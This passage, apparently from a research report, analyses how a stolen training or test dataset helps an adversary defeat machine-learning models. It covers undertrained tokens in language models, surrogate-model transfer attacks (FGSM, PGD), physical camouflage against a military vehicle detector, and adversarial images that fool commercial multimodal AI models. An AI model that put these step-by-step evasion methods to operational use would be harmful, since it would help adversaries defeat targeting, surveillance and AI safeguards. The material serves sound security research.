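The National Academies committee was certain that its model, trained without below-freezing data, would fail in the cold, but counting the examples in a dataset can't establish that. The detector might find trucks in snow quite well if it has learned their outlines, and badly if it relies on the colour of the ground. Gaps in the data still attract attackers, the committee explains, because AI models can't reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data. The detector may therefore give the crew no warning that its output is unreliable.

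Gaps can also open after the developers stop collecting data. The committee lists slowly changing landscapes, dirt on the sensors and sensor software updates as causes. If the photographs carry dates and camera details, an intruder can see how old they are and which equipment took them, then look for what has changed since.

### Tokens that a language model has hardly seen

Researchers can check more exactly whether gaps in the training data lead to failures in language models, because these models read text as tokens from a fixed list, called the vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Developers often build the vocabulary from a different, smaller collection of text than the training data. If a string was common in that collection but rare in the training data, the vocabulary contains a token that the model was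 hardly trained on.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) looked for undertrained tokens in a wide range of models. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a notorious example. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by the traces that a lack of training leaves in a model's parameters. For instance, the numbers that represent a rarely seen token may stay near their small starting values. They then gave the model prompts that should make it repeat the token, and counted a failure if the token's probability never reached 1%.

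For one model, OLMo v1.7, this ranking closely matched how often each token appeared in the training data, from tokens the model had never seen to the most common ones. An intruder with the training data could therefore probably get a similar ranking just by counting tokens.

When Land and Bartolo tested 49,575 of OLMo's tokens, 191 failed, or about 1 in 260. Among the 993 tokens that the ranking marked as least trained, 175 failed, or about 1 in 6. Testing only that shortlist would find 92% of the failures with 2% of the tests. But the other 818 shortlisted tokens passed, so most of these gaps in training did not cause this failure. The test was strict, and some tokens that passed may still cause trouble in other prompts. Across models, typically 5% to 50% of the shortlisted tokens failed.

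The number of failures depended heavily on how well the vocabulary matched the training data. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers used the same dataset for both, had 10 failures among 993 shortlisted tokens. OLMo used the same vocabulary but different training data, and had more than 17 times as many. Land and Bartolo could trace odd tokens to single documents in the published data behind StarCoder2's vocabulary. For example, several words for Swiss German dialects came from one file of solutions to a word game.

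Newer models still have the problem. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) cites reports of such tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In its own tests, 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary and 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's failed, far more than the 0.1–1% that Land and Bartolo typically found. But *GlitchPatch* counts a token as faulty if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters. A model may fail at spelling or counting for reasons unrelated to how often the token appeared in training, so the higher figures don't mean that coverage has got worse.

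Researchers have also automated the search for faulty tokens. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises several tools, including GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters in the numbers that represent tokens, and GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make the model's predictions most uncertain. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes how to find the reverse problem, groups of words that appeared so often in training that they strongly affected the model's parameters. It found such groups in a small Qwen model, including some that the developers probably didn't want it to learn. These tools need the trained model, so an intruder who has only the data would have to count how often tokens and words appear in it instead.

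### What the test set adds

A stolen test set shows which conditions the developers checked. If the intruder also has the test plan, they may learn the metric the developers used to judge performance and the score required to pass.

An intruder who knows the pass mark can work out how bad a failure the test could have missed. Suppose the test uses 10,000 photographs of one truck each, 200 of them taken in snow, and the detector has to find 95% of the trucks. It could miss all 200 trucks in snow and 300 others and still pass. So if the test plan has a single overall pass mark, the intruder knows that the detector may fail completely in snow. If the plan instead requires 95% in each kind of weather, a detector that passed found at least 190 of the 200 trucks in snow, and the intruder should look for a weakness elsewhere.

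An adversary can tell from the choice of metric which errors the developers were willing to accept. Recall is the share of real trucks that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that really are trucks. Developers can usually raise one by accepting a lower value for the other. The National Academies committee notes that a system for targeting weapons may need high precision, while one for surveillance may need high recall. An adversary who wants to hide a truck has a better chance against the targeting system, because it misses more trucks. Decoys meant to waste the crew's time would work better against the surveillance system, because it makes more false detections.

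Held-back data can also reveal the threshold. Lowd and Meek used such data to set their spam filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. (They thought this less excessive than it sounds, since users had mislabelled some messages.) An intruder with those messages, the training data and the 10% figure could calculate the naive Bayes filter's threshold the same way. In the earlier example, if the threshold were 2 instead of zero, two good words would be enough to get the message through, since they lower its score from 7.5 to about 1.5.

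### Where counting goes wrong

Counting patterns in the data doesn't always reveal what the model learned, because the learning algorithm may ignore some of them. Lowd and Meek, for example, dropped every feature that occurred fewer than 10 times in the training data, so a word that appeared in nine legitimate messages and no spam had no effect on their filters. Wittel and Wu got most of their spam past SpamBayes by adding 100 common words, but the same method got none of it past CRM114, even though both filters had the same messages available for training.

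Some patterns are also part of what the label means. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" follows from "dog", so a model that connects the two has learned something true. In the vehicle photographs, wheels and dirt tracks might both have a high PMI with "truck". A person can see that wheels are part of the truck and dirt tracks aren't, but can't tell from the counts how much the detector relies on each.

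Counting words in the data can also miss weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a given paragraph. They searched for triggers, words that made the model choose a false answer such as "january 2014" when placed around it. Some of these words had high PMI, such as "because" for "why" questions. But one successful trigger for "who" questions contained "how", which never appears within four words of the answer to such a question in the data. When they built triggers from high-PMI words alone, the best of 20 attempts did only slightly better than inserting the false answer by itself.

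The data may also be out of date. After Lowd and Meek's strongest attack, their naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. Once retrained on additional messages that included examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. A stolen copy of the data therefore stays useful only briefly when the operator retrains the filter every week, at least if the spammer's favourite words appear in the new training messages. Weaknesses in language models can disappear even without retraining. Tang and colleagues repaired 85% of the faulty tokens in ten models by replacing each with smaller tokens that spell the same text, leaving the models unchanged.

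These errors matter more when a wrong guess has serious consequences. If only one in six candidate weaknesses is real, as on OLMo's shortlist, a spammer can still try them all by sending a few emails. A truck driver who picks the wrong one may lose the truck, and so has good reason to try the candidates on a surrogate model first.

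## How does a dataset become an attack on a model the adversary has never seen?

An intruder can train a surrogate model on the detector's photographs, read the surrogate's parameters and test it as often as they like. Inputs that fool the surrogate will sometimes fool the real detector too. The National Academies committee had doubts about attacks that need free access to a model, but it acknowledged that an adversary might develop one on a more accessible model and then use it on the target.

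### The surrogate method

The attack has four steps:

1. Train one or more surrogate models on the exposed data. Several with different designs are better than one, because the intruder doesn't know which design the developers chose.
2. Take an input that the adversary wants the victim model to get wrong, such as a photograph of a truck, and compute a small change that raises the surrogates' loss.
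3. Show the changed input to other models trained on the same data that played no part in step 2. Keep it only if it fools them as well.
4. Use it on the victim.

Step 3 works like a held-out test set. A change computed on one model may exploit a quirk of that model alone. If the change also fools models that weren't used to compute it, it probably exploits something these models share, and the victim model may share it too.

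Step 2 uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is a list with one number per feature (for a photograph, one per colour value of each pixel), which gives how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. The simplest attack based on it comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss:

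$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(h_{\hat\theta}(x),\, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ is its correct label and $x'$ is the changed input. The surrogate is $h_{\hat\theta}$, whose parameters $\hat\theta$ stand in for the victim's. As before, the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to $x$, and "sign" replaces each positive number in it with $+1$ and each negative number with $-1$, leaving zeros unchanged. The adversary chooses $\epsilon$, the most that any feature may change. With several surrogates, the adversary can use the average of their losses.

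Goodfellow and colleagues applied this one step to a network that misclassified about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits. With $\epsilon$ at 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

The formula treats the gradient as if it stayed the same along the whole step, which is only roughly true. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe a stronger version called projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

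$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(h_{\hat\theta}(x^{(t)}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

$x^{(t)}$ is the input after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. If a step leaves the set of permitted inputs, the projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted one. If no feature may change by more than $\epsilon$, $\Pi$ reduces any larger change to $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search up to 100,000 times per image from random points near the original. The loss levelled off after a few steps each time, at similar values, so an adversary probably needs few restarts.

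The permitted set can also reflect practical limits. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) attacked detectors of malicious Android apps. They allowed their algorithm only to add features to an app, because removing any could stop the app from working. For a truck, the permitted set might be the patterns someone could print on a tarpaulin.

An intruder with a surrogate should usually make the largest permitted change. In their digit attack, Papernot and colleagues looked for the smallest change that worked, which makes sense for someone who has the victim model. But a change that only just fools the surrogate may narrowly fail on the victim. Demontis and colleagues therefore looked for the change that made the surrogate most confident in the wrong answer, and noted that such attacks are known to transfer better.

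### A linear example

Suppose the detector computes a score from three features of a photograph and reports a truck if the score is above zero. The score is a weighted sum, and the weights are $(2, -1, 1)$. The intruder doesn't know these weights, but has trained a surrogate on the same photographs, and its weights are $(1.8, -0.7, 1.2)$.

To hide a truck, the intruder has to lower the score. In a linear model, the score rises with each feature that has a positive weight and falls with each that has a negative one. So the intruder moves every feature against the sign of the surrogate's weight. If each may move by 0.2, the change is $(-0.2, +0.2, -0.2)$, and it has this effect on the victim's score:

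$$2(-0.2) + (-1)(0.2) + 1(-0.2) = -0.8$$

A truck that scored 0.6 now scores −0.2, and the detector misses it.

The surrogate's weights were all slightly wrong, but the attack uses only their signs, which were right. So someone with the victim's actual weights would have made the same change. Without either model, the intruder would have to guess among the eight ways to move three features up or down by 0.2, and only this one brings the score below zero.

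Sign errors matter, especially for large weights. If the surrogate had the wrong sign for the second weight, the victim's score would fall by only 0.4, and the detector would still find the truck. If it had the wrong sign for the first weight, the score wouldn't change.

With more features, much smaller changes to each feature are enough. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has $n$ weights of average size $m$, an attack that changes each feature by $\epsilon$ moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 1,000 weights of size 1, changing each feature by 0.001 moves the score by 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. A photograph has millions of colour values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

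### Why separate models make the same mistakes

The example assumed that the surrogate's weights would resemble the victim's. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they should, because neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, and training on the same data, or even on different parts of it, leads to roughly the same weights.

They tested the idea by computing altered digits on a deep network and giving them to a simple linear classifier. When both models got a digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would produce a match about 11% of the time. A deliberately nonlinear network agreed with the deep one 54.3% of the time on the same measure. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a large part of transfer, but not all of it.

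A more influential explanation concerns the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels written as $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

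$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value the adversary can reach. In photographs of animals, ears might be a robust feature, and a faint texture that people don't notice might be a useful but non-robust one. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both, since its only objective is to reduce error. Two models trained on the same data will therefore tend to learn the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses those features will fool both models.

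To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary model would put it in a different class, then gave it that class's label. A photograph of a cat, altered so that the model would classify it as a dog, entered the new training set labeled "dog", although people would still see a cat. They trained new models on these images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

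| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Every label in the altered sets looked wrong to a person, yet the models learned to recognise ordinary images more accurately than by guessing, which would give 10% on CIFAR-10. Only the small change connected the altered cat to the label "dog", so the change must have contained something that also helps to recognise real dogs.

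The last row of the table is the strongest evidence. In that version, all the cats might be labelled "dog" and all the dogs "bird", so a model that learned from the visible shapes would call every real dog a bird and get almost everything wrong. With randomly chosen labels, some of the accuracy could instead come from robust features, because the researcher Gabriel Goh found that a little information from them leaked into that dataset. But he estimated that this leakage accounted for only a small amount of the accuracy.

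To connect this result to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images and measured how well each did on the ordinary test set. The better a design did on that test, the more often attacks computed on the original model also fooled ordinary models of that design. This fits the idea that attacks transfer because models share fragile features.

For the intruder, this means part of the detector's weakness is already in the photographs. In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an attack-resistant model. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a model that was also considerably resistant. If the training data makes a model fragile, a copy of that data should help someone find where the model is fragile.

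### Challenges to the feature explanation

Some adversarial inputs don't seem to involve features at all. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit any useful feature of the data. Models trained on them don't learn to recognise ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such inputs "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

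*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the more basic claim that non-robust features are real and useful. Ilyas and colleagues extracted these features from models trained in the standard way on labelled images. A pattern useful to such models might be peculiar to how they learn, and of little use to models that learn differently.

These objections would limit the intruder but not rule out the attack. Nakkiran's inputs were designed not to transfer, and an intruder who found one like them on a surrogate would probably discard it at step 3. The victim will also have blind spots that nobody can find by studying other models. If fragile features depend on the training method, the intruder needs to know roughly how the developers trained the detector as well as what they trained it on.

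An early result supports that last point. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on the same digits, one normally and one by adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. The ordinary network had an error rate of 89.4% on attacks computed on itself, but only 40.9% on attacks computed on the adversarially trained network.

### Three things that determine success

Demontis and colleagues worked out how much damage a transferred attack should do. They assumed that the change is small enough for the loss to rise in a straight line. Suppose the adversary may move the input by a total distance of $\epsilon$ and moves it in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. The victim's loss then rises by about

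$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \cdot S \cdot R$$

$S$ is the size of the victim's own gradient, which measures how sensitive the victim is to small changes. $R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, the attack makes the victim more accurate. In the linear example, the gradients have the same alignment as the weights:

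$$R = \frac{(2)(1.8) + (-1)(-0.7) + (1)(1.2)}{\sqrt{6}\,\sqrt{5.17}} \approx 0.99$$

An attack of this kind on the surrogate would be about 99% as effective as one that used the victim's real weights.

The remaining factor, $V$, is how much the surrogate's loss at a given input varies when the adversary trains it on different samples of similar data. If $V$ is large, the change that looks best on one surrogate may be useless on another, and probably on the victim.

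The researchers tested these ideas on handwritten 8s and 9s and on about 125,000 Android apps. They used six learning algorithms, each in a simple and a complex version. In the digit experiment, they trained each victim on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and the attacker never queried the victim. Simple victims were harder to fool than complex ones trained with the same algorithm. Simple surrogates were better on average for building attacks, even with only a fifth as much training data, because their loss varied less.

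An intruder can't change $S$, which is a property of the victim. They can improve $R$ and $V$ by choosing a simple surrogate, and the exact training data may help as well. $V$ measures what happens when the training sample changes, and an intruder with the victim's own sample doesn't have that problem. (They still have to cope with other differences, such as the random numbers that start each training run.)

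In the digit experiment, one victim model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees that each compare features with thresholds. One tree checked whether a pixel was above 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which was too little to see but enough to change the tree's answer. The training algorithm picks such thresholds from values in the training data, so an attacker who has the data could guess roughly where many of them are.

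Even with good surrogates, having the data is usually less useful to an attacker than having the model. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against attackers with full access and more than 64% against transfer attacks. On handwritten digits, the figures were 89% and 95%.

### What the test data is for

Every attack in this section starts from an ordinary input, $x$. For the vehicle detector, this should be a photograph of a truck taken from the right altitude with the right kind of camera. The stolen test set already contains thousands of suitable photographs with correct labels, so an intruder doesn't need to rent a plane to take them. Demontis and colleagues also started their attacks from test items, including 1,000 malicious apps. Against nonlinear models, they ran each search twice, because a search from only one point can get stuck. The second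 search started from an item of the opposite class, moved as far toward the original as the rules required.

The intruder can also use the test set to score each surrogate without querying the real detector. If the stolen files include the detector's score, the intruder can check whether a surrogate performs about as well. If they include the detector's answer for each photograph, the intruder can pick the surrogate whose mistakes are most similar to the detector's.

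The offline check in step 3 can raise the success rate. Suppose an intruder has 100 altered photographs, of which 30 would fool the victim. A check model is fooled by 80% of those 30 and by 20% of the other 70. If the intruder keeps only the photographs that fool the check model, they have 24 that work and 14 that don't, so the share that works rises from 30% to 63%. A second check model would help less if it had the same design, since it would mostly be wrong about the same photographs. The intruder can't use checks of this kind to learn how the victim differs from all of the models they have trained.

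### From pixels to paint

A truck driver has to make the computed change with paint, netting or a tarpaulin, and the camera will not record that change exactly. In the linear example, suppose the paint is a little faded and the light is poor, so each feature moves by 0.1 instead of 0.2. The victim's score then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the detector still finds the truck.

Many things can weaken a physical attack. Printers and paints can't reproduce every colour. If the aircraft comes from another direction, each patch of the pattern lands on different pixels or disappears from view. Dust can cover the pattern. At a greater distance, the truck takes up fewer pixels, so the image loses fine detail.

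Software between the camera and the model can also undo the change. Suppose the system shrinks each image by averaging neighbouring pixels. If the attack raises one pixel by 3 steps and lowers the next by 3, their average stays the same, and the model receives no trace of the attack. Rounding and compression can also remove small changes. An intruder who has only the finished training images may not know how the system processes a new photograph before it reaches the model. The data can help if it includes both the raw camera files and the processed versions, because comparing them would reveal the processing.

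Attackers can prepare for conditions they can't predict by computing a single change over many versions of the image, such as versions with different crops, sizes and brightness. A change that raises the average loss over all these versions is more likely to survive whatever the camera and the software do to it. But it has to use coarser patterns than a change computed for one exact image, and it usually has to be larger.

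Physical attacks have worked, at least in experiments. The committee mentions a study by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues in which an image classifier mistook an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. But the committee also concluded that research on adversarial attacks relies on benchmark datasets that are inadequate for simulating operational attacks. A high success rate on image files is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on real trucks.

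### Transfer to current models

Most recent transfer research attacks multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Companies keep the parameters of the best-known models secret, so outsiders must use surrogates. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three versions of CLIP, a publicly available model that matches images with captions, as surrogates. They altered each photograph so that CLIP's internal representation of it moved toward that of a quite different picture, and they computed the change without querying the victim models.

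An attack counted as successful if the victim's description of the altered photograph was similar enough to its description of the other picture. This is harder than hiding a truck, since the victim has to describe something specific that isn't there. On ten commercial models, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average. Two attacks published in 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, succeeded 36.2% and 44.0% of the time on the same models with the same surrogates.

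The success rate depended heavily on how much the attack could change each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255:

| Largest change | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Average of six commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 52.0% | 40.0% | 53.0% | 47.7% |
| 12 steps | 64.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 16 steps | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 81.4% |

Even the smallest of these limits is twice the 4 steps used in the ImageNet results Bunzel compiled. Setting GPT-5.5 to reason at length before answering didn't protect it either. In tests by Nie and colleagues, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with this reasoning and 64% without any.

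These attacks also work on newer models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Older attacks may be becoming less effective, however. One called MPCAttack averaged 45.2% on these five models, compared with 64.6% on the ten that Nie and colleagues tested, although differences between the two experiments could explain part of the drop.

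There is also some evidence that such changes survive processing the attacker can't see. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered pictures uploaded to GPT, Gemini and Claude models through their ordinary browser pages. All three described a panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants. The effect was only partial for a picture of a bird, where the descriptions drifted toward metal and scissors. These are selected examples. The method also uses the models' responses to guide the attack, so an intruder with only data couldn't copy it exactly.

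The choice of surrogate still matters. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attacks transfer between versions of LLaVA, an open multimodal model, with different vision encoders. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers for the language model. Attacks transferred well between encoders of the same family but poorly between families, even when the language model was the same. Those encoders had been hardened against attack, which may be why transfer between families was worse than Nie and colleagues found. An intruder who trains a surrogate on exactly the right photographs could still produce attacks that transfer poorly if its encoder is from a different family than the target's.

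Nie and colleagues got their results without any of the victims' training data. An attack using public tools already works most of the time against commercial models like these, so stolen data would help only if it improved on that attack.

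## How much does the exact data help, compared with a similar set?

Suppose one adversary steals the vehicle detector's exact photographs, and another collects a similar set by photographing trucks from a rented light aircraft. The theft helps only by as much as the first adversary's success rate exceeds the second's.

To measure how much the exact data helps, researchers have to change only the data. Few have done so, because most studies of transfer train the surrogate and the victim on the same images. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* that this gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because many companies publish what types of model they use but rarely publish their labelled data.

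### Sharing all, some or none of the data

Richards and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their attacker knew the victim's architecture but couldn't query the victim and had only one chance to attack. They trained the surrogate and the victim on half of a dataset each, and each model learned only half of the categories. They varied, in steps, how many categories the two models had in common and what percentage of the images in those categories (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%) both models had trained on. The training sets stayed the same size throughout.

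They repeated each combination five times and defined success as the accuracy that the victim $V$ lost on the shared categories:

$$\text{success} = \text{accuracy}(V, D) - \text{accuracy}(V, A(D))$$

Here $D$ is a set of test images and $A(D)$ is the same set after the attack alters them. If the victim's accuracy falls from 80% to 45%, the success rate is 35%.

The table gives the correlation between each kind of overlap and success. A value near 1 means success rose consistently with overlap, as one would expect. A value near 0 means there was no clear trend, and a negative value means success tended to fall as overlap increased.

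| Dataset | Correlation with shared categories | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 categories) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack did better when the two models shared no images than when they shared all of them. On CIFAR-100, it did better when they shared fewer categories. Even on Mini-ImageNet, where success correlated positively with both shared categories and shared images, the attack had a 35% success rate when the models shared half of the categories and 75% of the images, higher than in any neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues had no theory to explain these patterns.

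On both datasets with 100 categories, success rose quite consistently with the share of exact images. The one clear exception is CIFAR-10, where each model had only five categories to learn. But the correlations don't measure how much the exact data helped. A correlation of 0.8 could mean that it raised the success rate by 3 points or by 30.

The mismatch in this experiment was also very mild, because even when the two models shared no images, both halves came from the same collection, with the same cameras, sources and labelling rules. The photographer in the light aircraft would have a harder time, since their pictures would differ from the air force's in all of these ways.

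### Adversarial training and the masked attack

Richards and colleagues repeated the Mini-ImageNet test after hardening both models by adversarial training. Hardened victims were less accurate under attack than ordinary ones, by up to 5.9 percentage points, although the researchers had expected them to resist better. The harm was greatest when the models shared few categories. The researchers suspect that adversarial training had prepared the victim only for attacks built from its own categories. The proportion of exact images made almost no difference here (correlation 0.01).

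The hardened victims probably ended up with lower accuracy mainly because they were less accurate before the attacks. Hardening usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images too, and the attacks generally reduced accuracy less in hardened victims than in ordinary ones, so the result doesn't quite mean that the defence backfired.

The irregular results are a problem for the attacker as well as the defender. Success varied most from run to run when the models had few categories in common, so an attacker who didn't know the victim's categories couldn't predict how well a run would work.

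To fix this, Richards and colleagues designed a masked attack. An ordinary attack on the surrogate may exploit one easy confusion, such as between two breeds of dog, and fail if the victim has never learned the second breed. At each step, the masked attack hides a random selection of the surrogate's categories and computes a change using the rest. It does this 100 times with different selections and averages the results, so the final change doesn't depend on any one category.

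With this attack, the number of shared categories hardly mattered on CIFAR-100 or Mini-ImageNet, and success rose with the proportion of exact images. An attacker can also estimate their chances in advance by splitting their own data into two parts with few categories in common, training a surrogate on one and a mock victim on the other, and running the masked attack between them. According to Richards and colleagues, the success rate in this test is a reliable lower bound on the success rate against the real victim. That depends on the mock victim having the real victim's architecture, which their attacker knew.

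### Attacks built from twenty images

Other researchers have found that an attacker can succeed with very little data. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* reported early on that a small surrogate dataset was often enough to evade a detector of malicious PDF files. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) limited the attacker much further, to 20 images from two categories, with no access to the victim's training data and no queries.

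An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images memorises them, and attacks computed on it barely transfer. So Li and colleagues used auto-encoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and build a new image from it. In their best version, the network had to turn every image of one category into the same picture, chosen at random from that category, and every image of the other category into a second picture. It could do this only by learning to tell the categories apart.

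They attacked eight ImageNet classifiers with several such surrogates, and compared these with a standard network trained on the same 1.2 million images as those classifiers. The attack could change each colour value by up to a tenth of its range, about 25 steps out of 255.

| Surrogate | Training images | Victims' average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% |
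| Auto-encoder that copies its input | 20 | 57.8% |
| Auto-encoder that turns rotated images upright | 20 | 45.4% |
| Auto-encoder with one picture per category | 20 | 33.9% |
| The same, with 20 pairs of pictures | 20 | 31.3% |
| Standard network with the victims' data | 1,200,000 | 36.3% |

The best surrogate trained on 20 images did more damage to seven of the eight victims than the surrogate trained on their exact data. The exception was a ResNet, the same family of network as the surrogate trained on the exact data.

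The comparison slightly favours the small surrogates because their attacks ended with 100 steps of a technique designed to improve transfer, while the attack computed with the victims' data seems to have used only the basic method. An attacker with both the data and that technique might well have outperformed the small surrogates.

Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial service that recognises celebrities, run by the company Clarifai. With 10 photographs per attack, they reduced its accuracy from 100% to 15.4%. A surrogate trained on millions of faces reduced it to 14.3%, which is hardly better. But when they lowered the limit to about 20 steps, accuracy was 33.7% with the small surrogates and 21.9% with the large one. More data was worth 1 point under the loose limit and 12 under the tight one. (The large surrogate had more data, but not necessarily Clarifai's.)

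An attacker may not even need data. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that trains no surrogate and reports an average success rate of 98.13% on ten ImageNet models. In that experiment, a stolen training set could have raised the average by at most 1.87 percentage points.

### A similar set from a different source

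An adversary who collects a similar set may have the wrong model architecture or class balance (the number of training examples in each category) as well as different images. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) varied the data source, architecture and class balance together. For three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected one set of photographs through Google and another through Bing. They then trained 72 models and ran about 13,000 tests.

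Architecture mattered most. When the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture, attacks transferred fairly well even if one model was trained on Google's photographs and the other on Bing's. When the architectures differed, most attacks almost completely failed, whatever the data. Crude edits, such as covering part of the picture with a black square, were then more often the better choice.

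The effect of the data's source is less clear. Alecci and colleagues concluded that the source affects transfer, but their statistical test compared attacks going from Bing to Google with attacks going from Google to Bing. In both cases the attacker's data and the victim's data come from different sources, so the test can't show how much an attacker loses by not having data from the victim's source.

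Class balance had a clearer effect. Another task was telling men from women. When a victim had been trained on 20% men and 80% women, attackers could easily make it mistake a man for a woman, but the reverse was very hard. Attacks could also succeed much less often when the surrogate's training data had a different balance from the victim's. Someone with the exact data can see the balance the victim learned from, unless the developers adjusted it before training. If only a small share of the detector's training examples show trucks, the intruder learns that trucks are probably the easier category to disguise.

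*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same scheme, without class balance, to deepfake detectors. It describes attackers who share the defender's data distribution as rare in practice.

Attackers of commercial services usually know neither the data nor the architecture. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues trained surrogates on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten categories and tried 180 combinations of surrogate and attack on four image-recognition services. The second column below shows how often a service no longer recognised the object, and the third shows how often it gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate. A service can return several labels at once, so it may give the surrogate's wrong answer and still recognise the object.

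| Service | Object not recognised | Same wrong answer as the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These are averages over good and bad combinations, so they describe an attacker who picks one at random. Mao and colleagues also found that the service under attack accounted for 64.5% of the variation in how often it failed to recognise the object. Adding the choices about the surrogate's training data (whether it was first trained on all of ImageNet, and whether the training set included distorted or attacked images) raised this only to 65.6%. Adding the choice of attack algorithm raised it to 89.9%.

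A very crude method did better than the average attack. Mao and colleagues raised or lowered every colour value by a tenth of its range at random, and repeated this until the surrogate made a mistake. The services then failed to recognise 16.5% to 39.1% of the objects. If near-random noise works this well, there is little room for better surrogate training data to help. But Mao and colleagues didn't have any service's actual training data, so they can't rule out that it would have helped more.

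Both studies also qualify the earlier advice from Demontis and colleagues to use a simple surrogate. Mao and colleagues found that medium-depth networks sometimes did better than both shallower and deeper ones, and Alecci and colleagues found that the smallest network wasn't always the best choice. An intruder who has all the photographs therefore still has to guess which surrogate to train.

### When the adversary can ask the victim

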